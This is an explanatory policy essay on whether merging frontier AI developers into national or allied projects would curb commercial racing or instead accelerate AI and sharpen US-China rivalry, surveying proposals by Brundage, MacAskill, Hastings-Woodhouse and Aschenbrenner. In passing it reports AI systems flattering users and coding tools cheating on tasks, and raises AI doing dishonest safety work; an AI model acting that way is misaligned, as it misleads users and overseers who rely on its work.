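# Would merging AI developers into blocs reduce commercial racing or speed up frontier AI?

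## What consolidating AI developers into blocs would mean

In the debate over AI policy, consolidation means replacing the companies that build the most capable AI models in a country or alliance with a single project that makes the main development decisions. A common version has two such projects, one led by the United States and its allies and the other by China. Private companies now do this work and compete for customers, staff and computer chips. Supporters expect a merger to stop the companies within a bloc from rushing to beat one another. Critics expect it to create a larger, faster project and a more dangerous contest with the other bloc. Others would keep the companies separate and hold them all to the same rules.

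A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. A bloc is a country, or a group of allied countries, that acts as one side in AI development. Apart from skilled people, frontier developers most need compute, the computing power they use to run experiments, train models and run the finished models for customers. Analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one H100 chip from the American company Nvidia. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs at once, each the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023.

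Many of the proposals concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. Usage varies, and *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) defines AGI more strictly, as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area.

### Four things a merger could change

People arguing about mergers often confuse four things: the number of developers, commercial racing, pace, and the inter-bloc race. Commercial racing means going faster, or taking more risk, than a company would if it had no commercial rival. Pace is how fast the most capable models improve, whatever the reason. In the inter-bloc race, blocs go faster or take more risk because they fear a rival bloc's power, and the stakes are what each thinks it would lose by coming second. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*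 (2024) distinguishes these, which matters to its conclusions. It predicts that one Western project would mean less racing among Western firms, but reaches no conclusion on whether racing with China would increase or decrease.

Racing can decrease while AI development speeds up. Suppose a bloc has three equal developers with 100,000 chips each. Each wants to train a new model that requires 1.2 million chip-months, which takes 12 months. The managers of all three companies think such a model should get six months of safety testing, but each allows only one month because a rival would otherwise launch first. They release their models in month 13.

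If the three merge and the work divides cleanly across 300,000 chips, training takes four months. With no domestic competitors to beat, the managers allow the full six months of testing and release the model in month 10. The merger has eliminated commercial racing, and the model comes out three months earlier even with six times as much testing.

But if pooling the chips cut training only to eight months, the merged project would release in month 14, later than the three hurried companies. The bloc would break even at seven months of training, so pooling would have to make training about 1.7 times as fast before the bloc saved any time.

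Suppose a second bloc would reach the same capability in month 15. The merger would then increase the first bloc's lead, meaning the time its rival would need to reach its present capability, from two months to five. The first bloc could use the extra time to be more cautious, or its rival could become alarmed and speed up. The stakes can also rise without any transfer of chips, for instance if a government takes control of its labs and the other side concludes that AI has become a weapons programme.

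### The forms consolidation can take

The most conventional form is a corporate merger, in which two or more developers become one private company. Competition law is an obstacle to anything close to a monopoly. Some people think rising costs will lead to one anyway, since each generation of models needs more chips and electricity. Forethought accepts that rising costs will tend to reduce the number of developers but doubts that they will leave only one. If the revenue from AGI is more than double the cost of training it, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs, so a second company has a reason to stay in the market.

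Developers can also pool compute without consolidating, with each lab still deciding what to build. Labs already do something similar by renting. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, while SpaceX, which has its own frontier lab, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Renting moves chips from one rival to another, whereas a true pool would combine several fleets and let the labs take turns, so that each could train on more chips at once than it could otherwise get. Pooling would not add any chips, and a lab would lose time while waiting its turn.

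A government project goes much further because the state directly controls development. In the United States, the government might not need to buy or seize a company to do this. Hastings-Woodhouse describes how it could instead use the Defense Production Act. Under this law, the president can compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and can control how suppliers distribute essential materials, services and facilities. If the government used those powers to direct enough chips to its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model. The companies would still legally exist, with the same shareholders. Whether the government could do this without the support of Congress or the courts is disputed.

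Two government projects can have the same legal form but opposite purposes. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Hastings-Woodhouse outlines a project that would give a board of technical experts the legal power to block the training of a new model, and would keep open the option of abandoning fast development.

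A treaty project would belong to several governments. They would sign an agreement, set up a joint body and hire an existing company to do the training, so they wouldn't have to build a new laboratory. Unless the members also promised to stop other frontier training on their territory, the project would add a competitor instead of replacing the existing ones.

In a publicly chartered monopoly, a legislature gives one company the sole right to train frontier models and imposes duties in return. The owners may still be private. Forethought does not propose a charter, but one could include its ideas for limiting the power of a single project. The project would do only the initial training and safety testing, and would have to give private companies access to models close to its best. Those companies would adapt the models and compete to sell them. The rules could also restrict the project's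 right to make money, invest in media companies or lobby politicians.

The table sets out what each form would change on the day it took effect, before anyone had time to react.

| Form | Number of developers | Commercial racing | Pace | Stakes between blocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate merger | Falls by one for each firm absorbed | Stops between the merged firms; may continue with the rest | Can rise through pooled chips and staff | No direct change |
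| Shared compute, separate labs | No change | No direct change | Can rise if larger training runs outweigh the waiting | No direct change |
| Government project | Falls to one if the state shuts out other developers | Stops inside the bloc if no rival remains | Depends on the chips and the orders the state gives it | Can rise, since the state now builds the AI itself |
| Treaty project that hires a company | Falls to one among the members if they ban other frontier training | Stops among the members on the same condition | Depends on the contract | Can rise if one bloc signs alone; can fall if both sign |
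| Chartered monopoly | Falls to one by law | Stops in training; can continue among firms that sell the models | Depends on the charter | No direct change unless the charter gives the state control |

### The position in December 2026

The United States has five main frontier developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI, which many documents still call xAI. At the end of 2025, each used between about 0.6 million and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. China also has several developers, including DeepSeek and MiniMax.

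Neither government has begun to merge its developers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from June 2026, describes a long range of controls that come before a takeover, from reporting duties through conditions on release to secret work inside government facilities. Its author sees "soft nationalization" in the United States, where the labs stay in private hands but operate more and more like defence suppliers. "State steering" is the better term for China, where officials have many ways to direct private labs that still compete with each other. Consolidation would mean that a single project decides which model to train next. Each company still makes that decision for itself under the American programmes so far, including those announced since June that sound like a merger.

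One possible route to a bloc is shared government ownership. In June President Trump said the government might take direct stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly floating the idea that each leading AI company give 5% of its equity to American sovereign funds (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*). The idea has precedents outside frontier AI. By November the administration had bought into 40 companies, and its 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel made it the company's largest single shareholder (Klaassen, 2026, *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*). But three companies that were each 5% owned by the government would still be rivals unless it used its shares to combine them, and nobody has announced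 a plan to do that.

Purchasing gives AI companies a shared customer but does not pool their resources. In May 2026 the Department of War signed up eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The Genesis Mission, which Trump ordered in November 2025, comes closer to pooling. It directs the Department of Energy and the national laboratories to gather the country's scientific data on one platform and invites companies to bring their AI to it. However, the government owns the data, and the companies take part as separate firms. Representatives of 24 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, attended the first official meeting, according to Long's *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives* (2025).

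The phrase "national champions" is the most likely to mislead, since governments have often used it for a single favoured company in an industry. In mid-November the administration was planning to give the title to more than two dozen American firms, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI 'national champions'* that the purpose is to sell American chips and models abroad in packages that make it easier for foreign buyers to choose them over Chinese ones.

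In October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a group of four officials who coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies and with groups such as consumers and operators of critical infrastructure. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that it has no budget or legal authority. One of the four, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. In late September, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk had signed a one-page safety accord at the White House, while Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign. The accord sets no penalties or timetable. It is at most a very weak version of a common rule, which is a limit that binds every developer at once while they stay separate.

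Model release is the area where the government has come closest to making a company's decision for it. An executive order in June created a voluntary channel through which developers can give the government 30 days of access to a model before release. Around the same time, the government temporarily restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 because officials believed someone had found a way around its safeguards. The Cairo Review treats that episode as the first real test of who has authority over a finished model. The restriction was a serious intervention in Anthropic's business, but it did not affect what the company trained next or combine it with another developer.

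Some people still propose an outright government takeover of AI companies. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues for one, and a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). The administration leans the other way. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president, at the launch of the September accord, praised the approach of working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

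### What the answer depends on

No frontier developers have merged, so the effects of a merger can only be inferred. The invented bloc released its model in month 10 because the example assumes answers to four open questions. In the example, managers skimped on testing only because they had rivals, and stopped skimping as soon as the rivals were gone. In practice, fewer rivals may not mean less racing, because teams inside one project can also compete, and regulators might restrain separate companies without any merger. The example also assumes that three times the chips cut training to a third of the time. How much pooling would speed up real AI work is uncertain, because that work also depends on ideas and staff.

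In this scenario, the merger took no time, nobody resigned, and nobody spent half a year arguing over whose design to keep. Earlier mergers and joint projects in other fields are the best available guide to how often things go that smoothly. The rival bloc also continued towards month 15 without reacting to the merger. A real rival might merge its own developers, try to steal the new project's models, or look for ways to slow it down.

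## The case that one project per bloc would end commercial racing

Supporters of a merger think real AI companies, like those in the invented bloc, cut safety testing short for fear of a rival's launch. Miles Brundage, a former adviser at OpenAI, gathers evidence for this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if other developers did. In 2023 companies sometimes held a finished model back for many months, but by 2025 they were giving outside testers between a few days and a few weeks.

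Brundage argues that if the companies had simply become better at testing, fewer models should have reached the public with faults that were known or easy to find, yet OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users, and several companies' coding tools cheated on the problems they were given. This is decent evidence that the companies were rushing, but it doesn't show how much of the pressure came from rivals and how much from investors or the managers' own impatience, which could continue after a merger.

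Some people at the labs say they would slow down if others did. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big developers were willing. He answered "I think so", according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), and recalled an old hope that the labs would collaborate scientifically as AGI came near. In July, more than 1,200 employees of rival labs asked the US government to help build tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). Both statements are as consistent with a common rule for all developers as with a merger.

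### How a merger would remove the pressure

When several companies sell similar models, a company that delays a model for testing can permanently lose customers to a rival that launches in the meantime. If a single project makes all the bloc's frontier models, those customers have to wait, so testing delays the project's income but doesn't send it to a rival. The argument assumes that customers can't switch to a foreign model.

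A merger would also lengthen the leading developer's lead over its nearest rival, even before anyone pooled chips. If a bloc's best company is one month ahead of its nearest domestic rival and six months ahead of the other bloc, it can take one extra month for caution before it loses first place. After a merger, it could take six. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Brundage calls this "breathing room". He adds that a very large lead would reduce the danger from reckless newcomers, since a small project couldn't catch up even by ignoring safety.

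In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh describes a plan known as "burn the lead". The US government would work with willing developers, sabotage unwilling ones such as Chinese projects, and build a lead of at least a year. It would then spend that lead having AI systems research alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the aims people intend. Marsh would much rather see the United States and China agree to slow down, but thinks burning the lead would be safer than leaving private labs to race.

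Supporters also expect a merger to make better use of the people who know how to keep AI safe and hard to steal. Brundage points out that the industry's best security engineer now helps only one company, which may not be the one with the most capable model. In a merged project, that engineer would work on the system where a mistake could do the most harm.

Finally, companies keep research findings from one another to protect their commercial advantage. A single project would not have that reason for secrecy, but it might have a security reason. Brundage suggests dividing the project's discoveries among separate groups so that a leaker or defector couldn't take all of them to a rival, though he concedes that this might prove impractical. If the project did divide them, colleagues could end up knowing less about each other's work than supporters of a merger hope.

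### Brundage's "CERN for AI"

Brundage published his plan around December 2024, before Trump returned to office. He named it after CERN, the European physics laboratory whose member countries jointly build and manage expensive instruments. The United States would lead a few companies and countries in starting the project, and he hoped that every country would eventually join. He wanted the early members to include America's closest intelligence partners and the countries that supply chips and chipmaking equipment. He thought they could not put off the question of China for long.

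The members would first design chips and data centres from which nobody could steal a model's weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. They would aim for the highest of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Brundage saw the AI data centres in use as either large and insecure or small and secure. At this stage, the companies could share guards and a government power supply while each kept its own chips.

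Next they would agree on a safety plan. Companies would search one another's models for weaknesses, and outside scientists would study the inner workings of the most capable ones under secure conditions. Members would also decide how much risk to accept before each increase in capability. Brundage asks, for example, whether a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe would be acceptable, and wants the public to help answer.

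The members would only then pool their chips, engineers and research secrets to build more capable AI. Afterwards they would share the benefits worldwide, partly by giving people access to weaker versions of the most capable models.

Pooling comes last because Brundage expects it to speed up AI. A project that pooled first would soon have a stronger model than any single company has. Foreign spies could still get into its data centres, and its members would have no agreed rule for when to stop. Anyone who stole the model could run it without the project's precautions. Brundage calls pooling the most dangerous step if the members handle it badly, though he suspects that even a fairly reckless version would be safer than letting companies continue as they are.

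Under this order, companies could go on racing until the pooling began, because nothing in the security and safety stages stops them from developing new models. Brundage's suggestion for getting started would also let racing continue at first. One company would contribute 1% of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would raise its share to 3%, and so on. A company that had contributed 3% could still compete with the other 97%. He also doesn't specify how the members would sell what they built, and they might race to launch products based on the same shared model.

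Brundage wasn't sure this was the right plan, and he has since argued mostly for ways to check on separate companies. In his 2025 chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, he assumes that private firms will continue to lead. He calls for common safety and security standards, inspections to verify that developers follow them, and incentives such as making access to advanced chips conditional on compliance. In January 2026 he founded AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent safety audits of the top labs (Kahn, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026). In an April interview, *Why AI Needs Independent Auditors, with Miles Brundage* (Rozenshtein and Brundage, 2026), he argued for auditing whole companies instead of individual models. In August he wrote in the Guardian that a company betting on safety and longer development cycles does not automatically lose the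 race, according to a summary in AInauten's *I worked at OpenAI* (2026).

He may not have changed his mind. In the 2024 essay he was already considering an organisation that would work on both a CERN for AI and ways for sceptical outsiders to check AI systems. Audits could help prepare for a merger, or make one less necessary.

### Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, sets out voting rules and a draft treaty for a merged project. MacAskill also posted it as *My favourite version of an international AGI project* (2026). His model is Intelsat, which many governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. Like Brundage, he does not ask for a matching Chinese project. Either plan could lead to two rival projects if China stayed out and merged its own developers.

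The project's nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the supply of chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely.

The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. A further 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, whether or not they join, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages. Companies could buy shares but would get no votes. The United States could settle ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. If votes followed ownership exactly, the nine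 founders together would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision without outside support.

The project would end commercial racing by banning competing training runs. Nobody in a member country could train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations without the project's approval. The developer would also have to let inspectors check that the model was not learning to automate AI research in any significant way. The project could change the threshold, since developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. Countries outside the project that obeyed the same limit would get a share of the profits, access to some models, and a promise that members wouldn't use AI to violate their sovereignty. Countries that broke it would lose all AI-related trade with the members.

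The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. MacAskill accepts that this would bring AGI sooner so that the project could pause and restart development during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement. He thinks that even a pause of a few months could be hugely valuable then, because AI systems could also do safety research.

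A pause would produce more safety research if it came when AI systems could help. As a rough calculation, 1,000 safety researchers would do 500 person-years of work in a six-month pause. If AI systems added the equivalent of 50,000 more researchers, the same pause would produce 25,500 person-years. MacAskill thinks such systems could be useful even if their aims were somewhat wrong, as long as they were only about as capable as humans. The larger figure still depends on the AI doing honest safety work, or on people noticing when it doesn't.

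Supporters can also argue that governments will step in whether or not anyone plans for it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) predicts that if a private company is about to build AGI, its government will take over in haste and without involving other countries. If so, the choice is between a planned merger and an improvised one.

MacAskill has become less keen on the idea. In the note he already worries about bureaucracy, bad decisions and concentrated power. A footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, adds two doubts. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by better software alone would be fairly mild, which would make the power to pause during it less valuable. He also thinks it more likely that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment, which would weaken the reason for removing competition.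 He does not plan to take the research further.

His model also shows that a monopoly of this kind may not last. Intelsat faced competition from domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and its members privatised it in 2001, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance*. MacAskill asks only for a short monopoly, but it would have to last until he wants to use it.

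### Seven safeguards for a merged project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should merge its developers, but sets out how a government project could make itself careful. The proposal draws on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, a format in which the interviewer prepares some questions and follows up freely. Hastings-Woodhouse does not state how many experts took part, who they were or what the questions were. The result is therefore better evidence of what a careful project might look like than of what experts in general believe. It has seven safety features:

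1. Information escalation: technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever training passed a set amount of computing, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Staff who disagreed with a decision could challenge it anonymously through a representative.
2. Pause protocols: any member of the technical staff could have a training run halted. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people.
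3. Board oversight: a civilian board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would decide whether to train larger models or give existing ones wider access.
4. Audit and risk monitoring: one team would check that staff followed the safety rules, while another estimated the probability of catastrophe at each stage.
5. A geopolitics division: analysts would track rival countries' progress and plan for crises such as the theft of a model. They would work apart from the developers, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.
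6. A verification project: engineers at a national laboratory would develop ways to check whether countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI.
7. An automated research plan: the project would limit how far AI systems could speed up its own research, so that people could still supervise the work.

These features would also require caution. At each checkpoint, the developers would have to give the board a safety case (an evidence-backed argument that it is safe to continue), and a supermajority would have to accept it. If the board could not agree, work on that model would stop. Separate companies could adopt the same rule, but each would worry that a less careful competitor would overtake it. For Hastings-Woodhouse, a key advantage of a merged project is that it could set one standard without that fear.

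### Being able to slow down and choosing to

The main objection is that removing a project's rivals would let its managers be careful but wouldn't ensure that they are. Suppose the managers expect an extra month of testing to prevent $100 million of harm, but the month would cost them $80 million in customers lost to a rival and $40 million in idle staff and late income. They would skip the testing. A merger removes the $80 million loss, which makes the testing worthwhile. But if the president has promised the model by a certain date, and the managers would give up $70 million to avoid missing it, the delay costs them that $70 million plus the remaining $40 million, and they would still skip the testing.

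A developer can also benefit less from testing its models once it has a monopoly, because dissatisfied customers can't switch to a competitor. The risk of losing customers gives a company a reason to make its models reliable, and MacAskill now has more confidence in this kind of commercial incentive.

Political deadlines are the most obvious replacement for commercial ones. Hastings-Woodhouse expects an American project would probably aim to reach AGI before the country's adversaries, and warns that fear of being overtaken could tempt it to accept some risk of catastrophe when tests were inconclusive. The proposed answer is the board, whose members the president might nominate and the Senate confirm, as with nuclear regulators. Such a board could resist some pressure, but it would face that pressure very early. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a full safety case for models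 much more advanced than those of 2025, so a board that followed its own rules would probably have to stop the project at once. Congress would then have to decide whether to let that decision stand.

MacAskill's voting rules leave a similar gap. Major decisions include deploying a model and releasing its weights, but not starting or pausing a training run. Two-thirds of the votes must approve a general scaling policy, but within that policy the United States could insist on continuing to train. The other founders could refuse to deploy the resulting model. They would also have access to kill switches in the project's data centres, though using one against an ally to get more testing would be drastic.

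Rivalry could also continue between teams inside the project, as it has in some earlier state programmes. Brundage says the project could not scale up every system, so its leaders would have to choose among competing designs. Each team would then want impressive results before the choice. Hastings-Woodhouse expects organisational incentives to favour people who are less cautious about safety unless strong safeguards prevent it. Supporters can reply that the project's managers decide what the winning team gets, so they can give the chips to the team with the best safety evidence and order the others to wait. No company can do that to a competitor, so a single project has a real advantage if its managers are not in a hurry themselves.

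The last worry is that a merger would absorb the people best placed to criticise it. Researchers at one lab can now criticise another lab's models without risking their jobs. Hastings-Woodhouse expects the project to recruit many or even most of the labs' staff, and suggests looking for board members in independent safety organisations. Critics inside the project would have the anonymous challenge procedure and stronger whistleblower protection. Several US agencies have similar channels, but fear of retaliation has often kept employees from using them.

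Brundage would rely more on openness. Outside scientists could study the most capable models, and the project would keep little secret except the model weights and some research methods. He warns that heavy secrecy would make other countries suspect an attempt to race ahead. Openness would be hardest to maintain in a bloc that already believed it was racing. Marsh expects leaders in such a race could easily claim that they needed exclusive access to the models for strategic reasons, and that letting others examine them would slow the country down.

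## The case that pooling would speed up AI and raise the stakes between blocs

Brundage and MacAskill both expect a pooled project to build more capable AI sooner. Brundage treats the extra speed as a danger, and MacAskill treats it as a drawback worth accepting. Others want a national project for its speed, because they think the United States has to reach AGI before China and doubt that separate companies can manage it. Opponents of a race also believe a determined national effort would speed up AI, and they object to it for that reason. Neither group has measured how much faster such a project would go.

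### The advocates of a national project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a hedge fund, made the best-known case in 2024. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the leading American labs would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks). A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. The government would gather the West's best scientists and every chip it could find. Whoever ran the project would have "to build AGI, and to build it fast", because a lead of months might decide a war. According to Fortune (2025), he meant the essay, in a sense, as a new version of the "Long Telegram", the diplomat George Kennan's cable warning Washington about the Soviet Union.

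In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach interprets Aschenbrenner's plan as the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. Aschenbrenner expects something closer to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing, perhaps a joint venture between the labs, the cloud companies and the government. He says he is mainly predicting this, but he also argues for it. He thinks that private labs can't keep out Chinese spies, that no chief executive should command what amounts to a superweapon, and that regulation would be too slow for a year in which the situation changed every week.

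The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made a similar demand that November, with all 12 commissioners in favour. Its first recommendation was a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress would let the government sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that determines which orders suppliers fill first. The Commission wanted to speed the companies up with money and priority access to supplies, but did not ask them to merge. The journalist Garrison Lovely, in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* (2024), called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare".

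The most detailed plan, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), is also the most doubtful about speed. It draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists, conducted for Gladstone AI, a firm that studies AI and national security. Harris and Harris want the United States to build a substantial lead over China and write of an "imperative for speed". But they believe Chinese spies have almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab, so American discoveries may reach China's armed forces before America's own. They conclude that "there is no lead for us to lose" until the labs are secure.

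Harris and Harris would therefore put security first in their project, which would slow it down. A former special forces operator told them that an attack costing under $20,000 could disable a key part of a data centre, and the data centre's security chief thought repairs would take at least six months. The project would also have to build new data centres, because several teams had so far found no way to upgrade existing ones to the necessary standard. Most of the specialists also doubted that the government could run such a project day to day, so Harris and Harris would leave that work to companies, with officials supervising. They mention a merger only in footnotes, where they suggest concentrating private investment in one project and dividing its revenue according to each lab's market value at the time of the merger.

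Only Aschenbrenner makes a merger central to his argument. The Commission's programme could go ahead with five competing contractors, which would speed up AI without ending any commercial racing.

### Their predictions by December 2026

Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, the project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, and superintelligence to arrive by 2030. No merger has begun, but the period he predicted has only just started. The new controls on model release could be early steps towards his project, or the government could go no further. He also thought rising costs would leave two or three leading developers as AGI approached, and the United States still has five.

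The mood has changed less than he expected. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a New York Times report from September 2026 headlined "Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers". A day later, the newspaper reported President Trump's view that the country needs only a smart president to rein in AI.

The government has adopted the Commission's goal of winning the race, but it has not combined the companies into a joint project. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title.

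In April 2025 Harris and Harris reported that many people in Silicon Valley thought AI was less than a year from automating most software engineering. At the time, AI was writing as much as half the code at some labs. It now writes most of the code at the leading labs, and Rendall and colleagues describe coding agents as crucial to AI engineering. The forecast was roughly right about the technology, but competing companies made this progress. That weakens the claim that the United States needs a national project to move quickly, though a pooled project might still have been faster.

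### Less time for safety at each level

The critics' central argument is that racing leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a race that doubles the speed of AI development, so that each generation of models is the most capable for only half as long. Researchers would have half the time to study those models and use them as assistants, so they would reach the next, more dangerous generation having done less safety work. A race would also move people and AI systems from safety to making models more capable. If both the time and the share of labour spent on safety halved, researchers would do a quarter as much safety work.

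People who favour racing reply that safety research needs capable models, both as subjects and as researchers, so slowing AI down would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that capable models help, but argue that racing shortens the time available for safety research with every generation of models, including the most useful ones. They add that some protections depend on laws, treaties and public debate, which AI can't speed up much. Someone could still use a perfectly obedient AI to seize power, or a frightened country could go to war to stop a rival from getting it.

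Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's last argument applies less well to a merger. Much safety research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities, and the results are of little use to a developer that can't risk stopping. Racing makes stopping harder, but the freedom to stop is one of the main reasons people propose a merger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are writing about countries that race, and their case counts against a merged project only if the project uses its pooled resources to move faster.

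The invented bloc from earlier shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose each of its three developers has 100 safety researchers, who work throughout training and testing.

| | Training | Testing | Safety work before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three separate developers | 12 months | 1 month | 325 person-years in total, 108 at each |
| Merged project that tests fully | 4 months | 6 months | 250 person-years |
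| Merged project that races another bloc | 4 months | 1 month | 125 person-years |

If the separate developers shared all their safety findings and never repeated one another's work, they would do better than either merged project. If they shared nothing, each model would have only 108 person-years of safety work, and even the hurried merger would do slightly better. It would lose that advantage if its managers moved half the safety staff to other work, leaving about 63 person-years. Labs publish some of their safety research, so the real situation is somewhere between these cases. The critics have a strong case against a merged project that races. To make the same case against one that takes its full six months, they would have to show that more than about three-quarters of the separate labs' safety work was both original and shared.

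### How the stakes can rise without any gain in speed

A merger could make AI more dangerous without speeding up development, by raising the harm that leaders expect from coming second. Suppose a project's leaders are considering a three-month delay for testing. They think it would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5% to 3% but raise the chance that a rival gets there first from 20% to 30%. If they rate the harm of a catastrophe at 100 and the harm of coming second at 10, the delay reduces the expected harm from a catastrophe by 2 points and increases the expected harm from coming second by 1, so they wait. If they rate coming second at 50, the increase is 5 points, so they skip the delay, even with the same chips, staff and test results. They would skip it whenever they rated coming second above 20.

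State control could push that number up. A company that comes second loses customers and perhaps its independence, while a government is more likely to ask whether the winner could dominate it militarily. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Aleksandr Wang that recalls the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Officials who thought that way about AI might accept a greater than 10% risk of losing control of it rather than fall behind.

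A pause would also be harder to defend. Few people outside the industry care when a company delays a model, but a president who has told the country that its survival depends on winning would have to explain why the national project had stopped while China's was still running. Aschenbrenner imagines a case in which safety tests look ambiguous and the project's leaders are considering a three-month delay when they receive intelligence that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. He thinks a government would handle this choice more seriously than a start-up would. It might, but it would also have the most reason to fear China.

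Chinese officials now face several competing American companies. After a merger, they would face one project, controlled by the president, with nearly all of America's frontier chips, and they would probably treat each of its advances as an advance by the American state. Each government would have a single, obvious opponent to worry about, although two governments might find it easier to reach an agreement than many companies would.

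Advocates can answer that the stakes come from the technology. If superintelligence would give its owner overwhelming power, China has as much to fear from OpenAI as from a government project. Harris and Harris concede that a national project would "invite adversaries like China to accelerate their own programs", but think the two countries are probably heading that way already. The advocates' answer is reasonable if Chinese leaders already share that view of superintelligence, but if they don't, an American crash programme could persuade them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a race has started, because researchers still move between leading labs and countries and many developers release their models openly.

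The same two philosophers use a simple game to show why expectations matter. Someone who favours racing would score the outcomes for a country at roughly 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither side races, 2 if both do, and 0 for holding back while the other side races. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the score from 2 to 1 if both sides race, because of the extra danger, and from 4 to 3 for racing alone, because a lead might not bring domination. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but it still does slightly better by racing if its rival races, scoring 1 instead of 0.

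Only the order of these scores matters, and the authors chose them to express their own arguments. Even so, the game shows what the two camps disagree about. If each country expects the other to hold back, neither has a reason to start racing. If one country announced a large national project as a race, its rival would have reason not to expect restraint.

Higher stakes also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues describe three risks of an AI race: losing it, starting a war, and losing control of the AI. Two of the three researchers also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the papers don't independently support each other, but the later one has much more on war. Governments can count a rival's missiles but can only guess at the military value of its AI, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. A country that expected to fall permanently behind might attack while it still could.

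The paper also gives reasons to doubt that this would happen. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and their leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But a merger could weaken the second reason, since no government would spend trillions of dollars on something it thought was science fiction.

### When a new bloc adds a competitor

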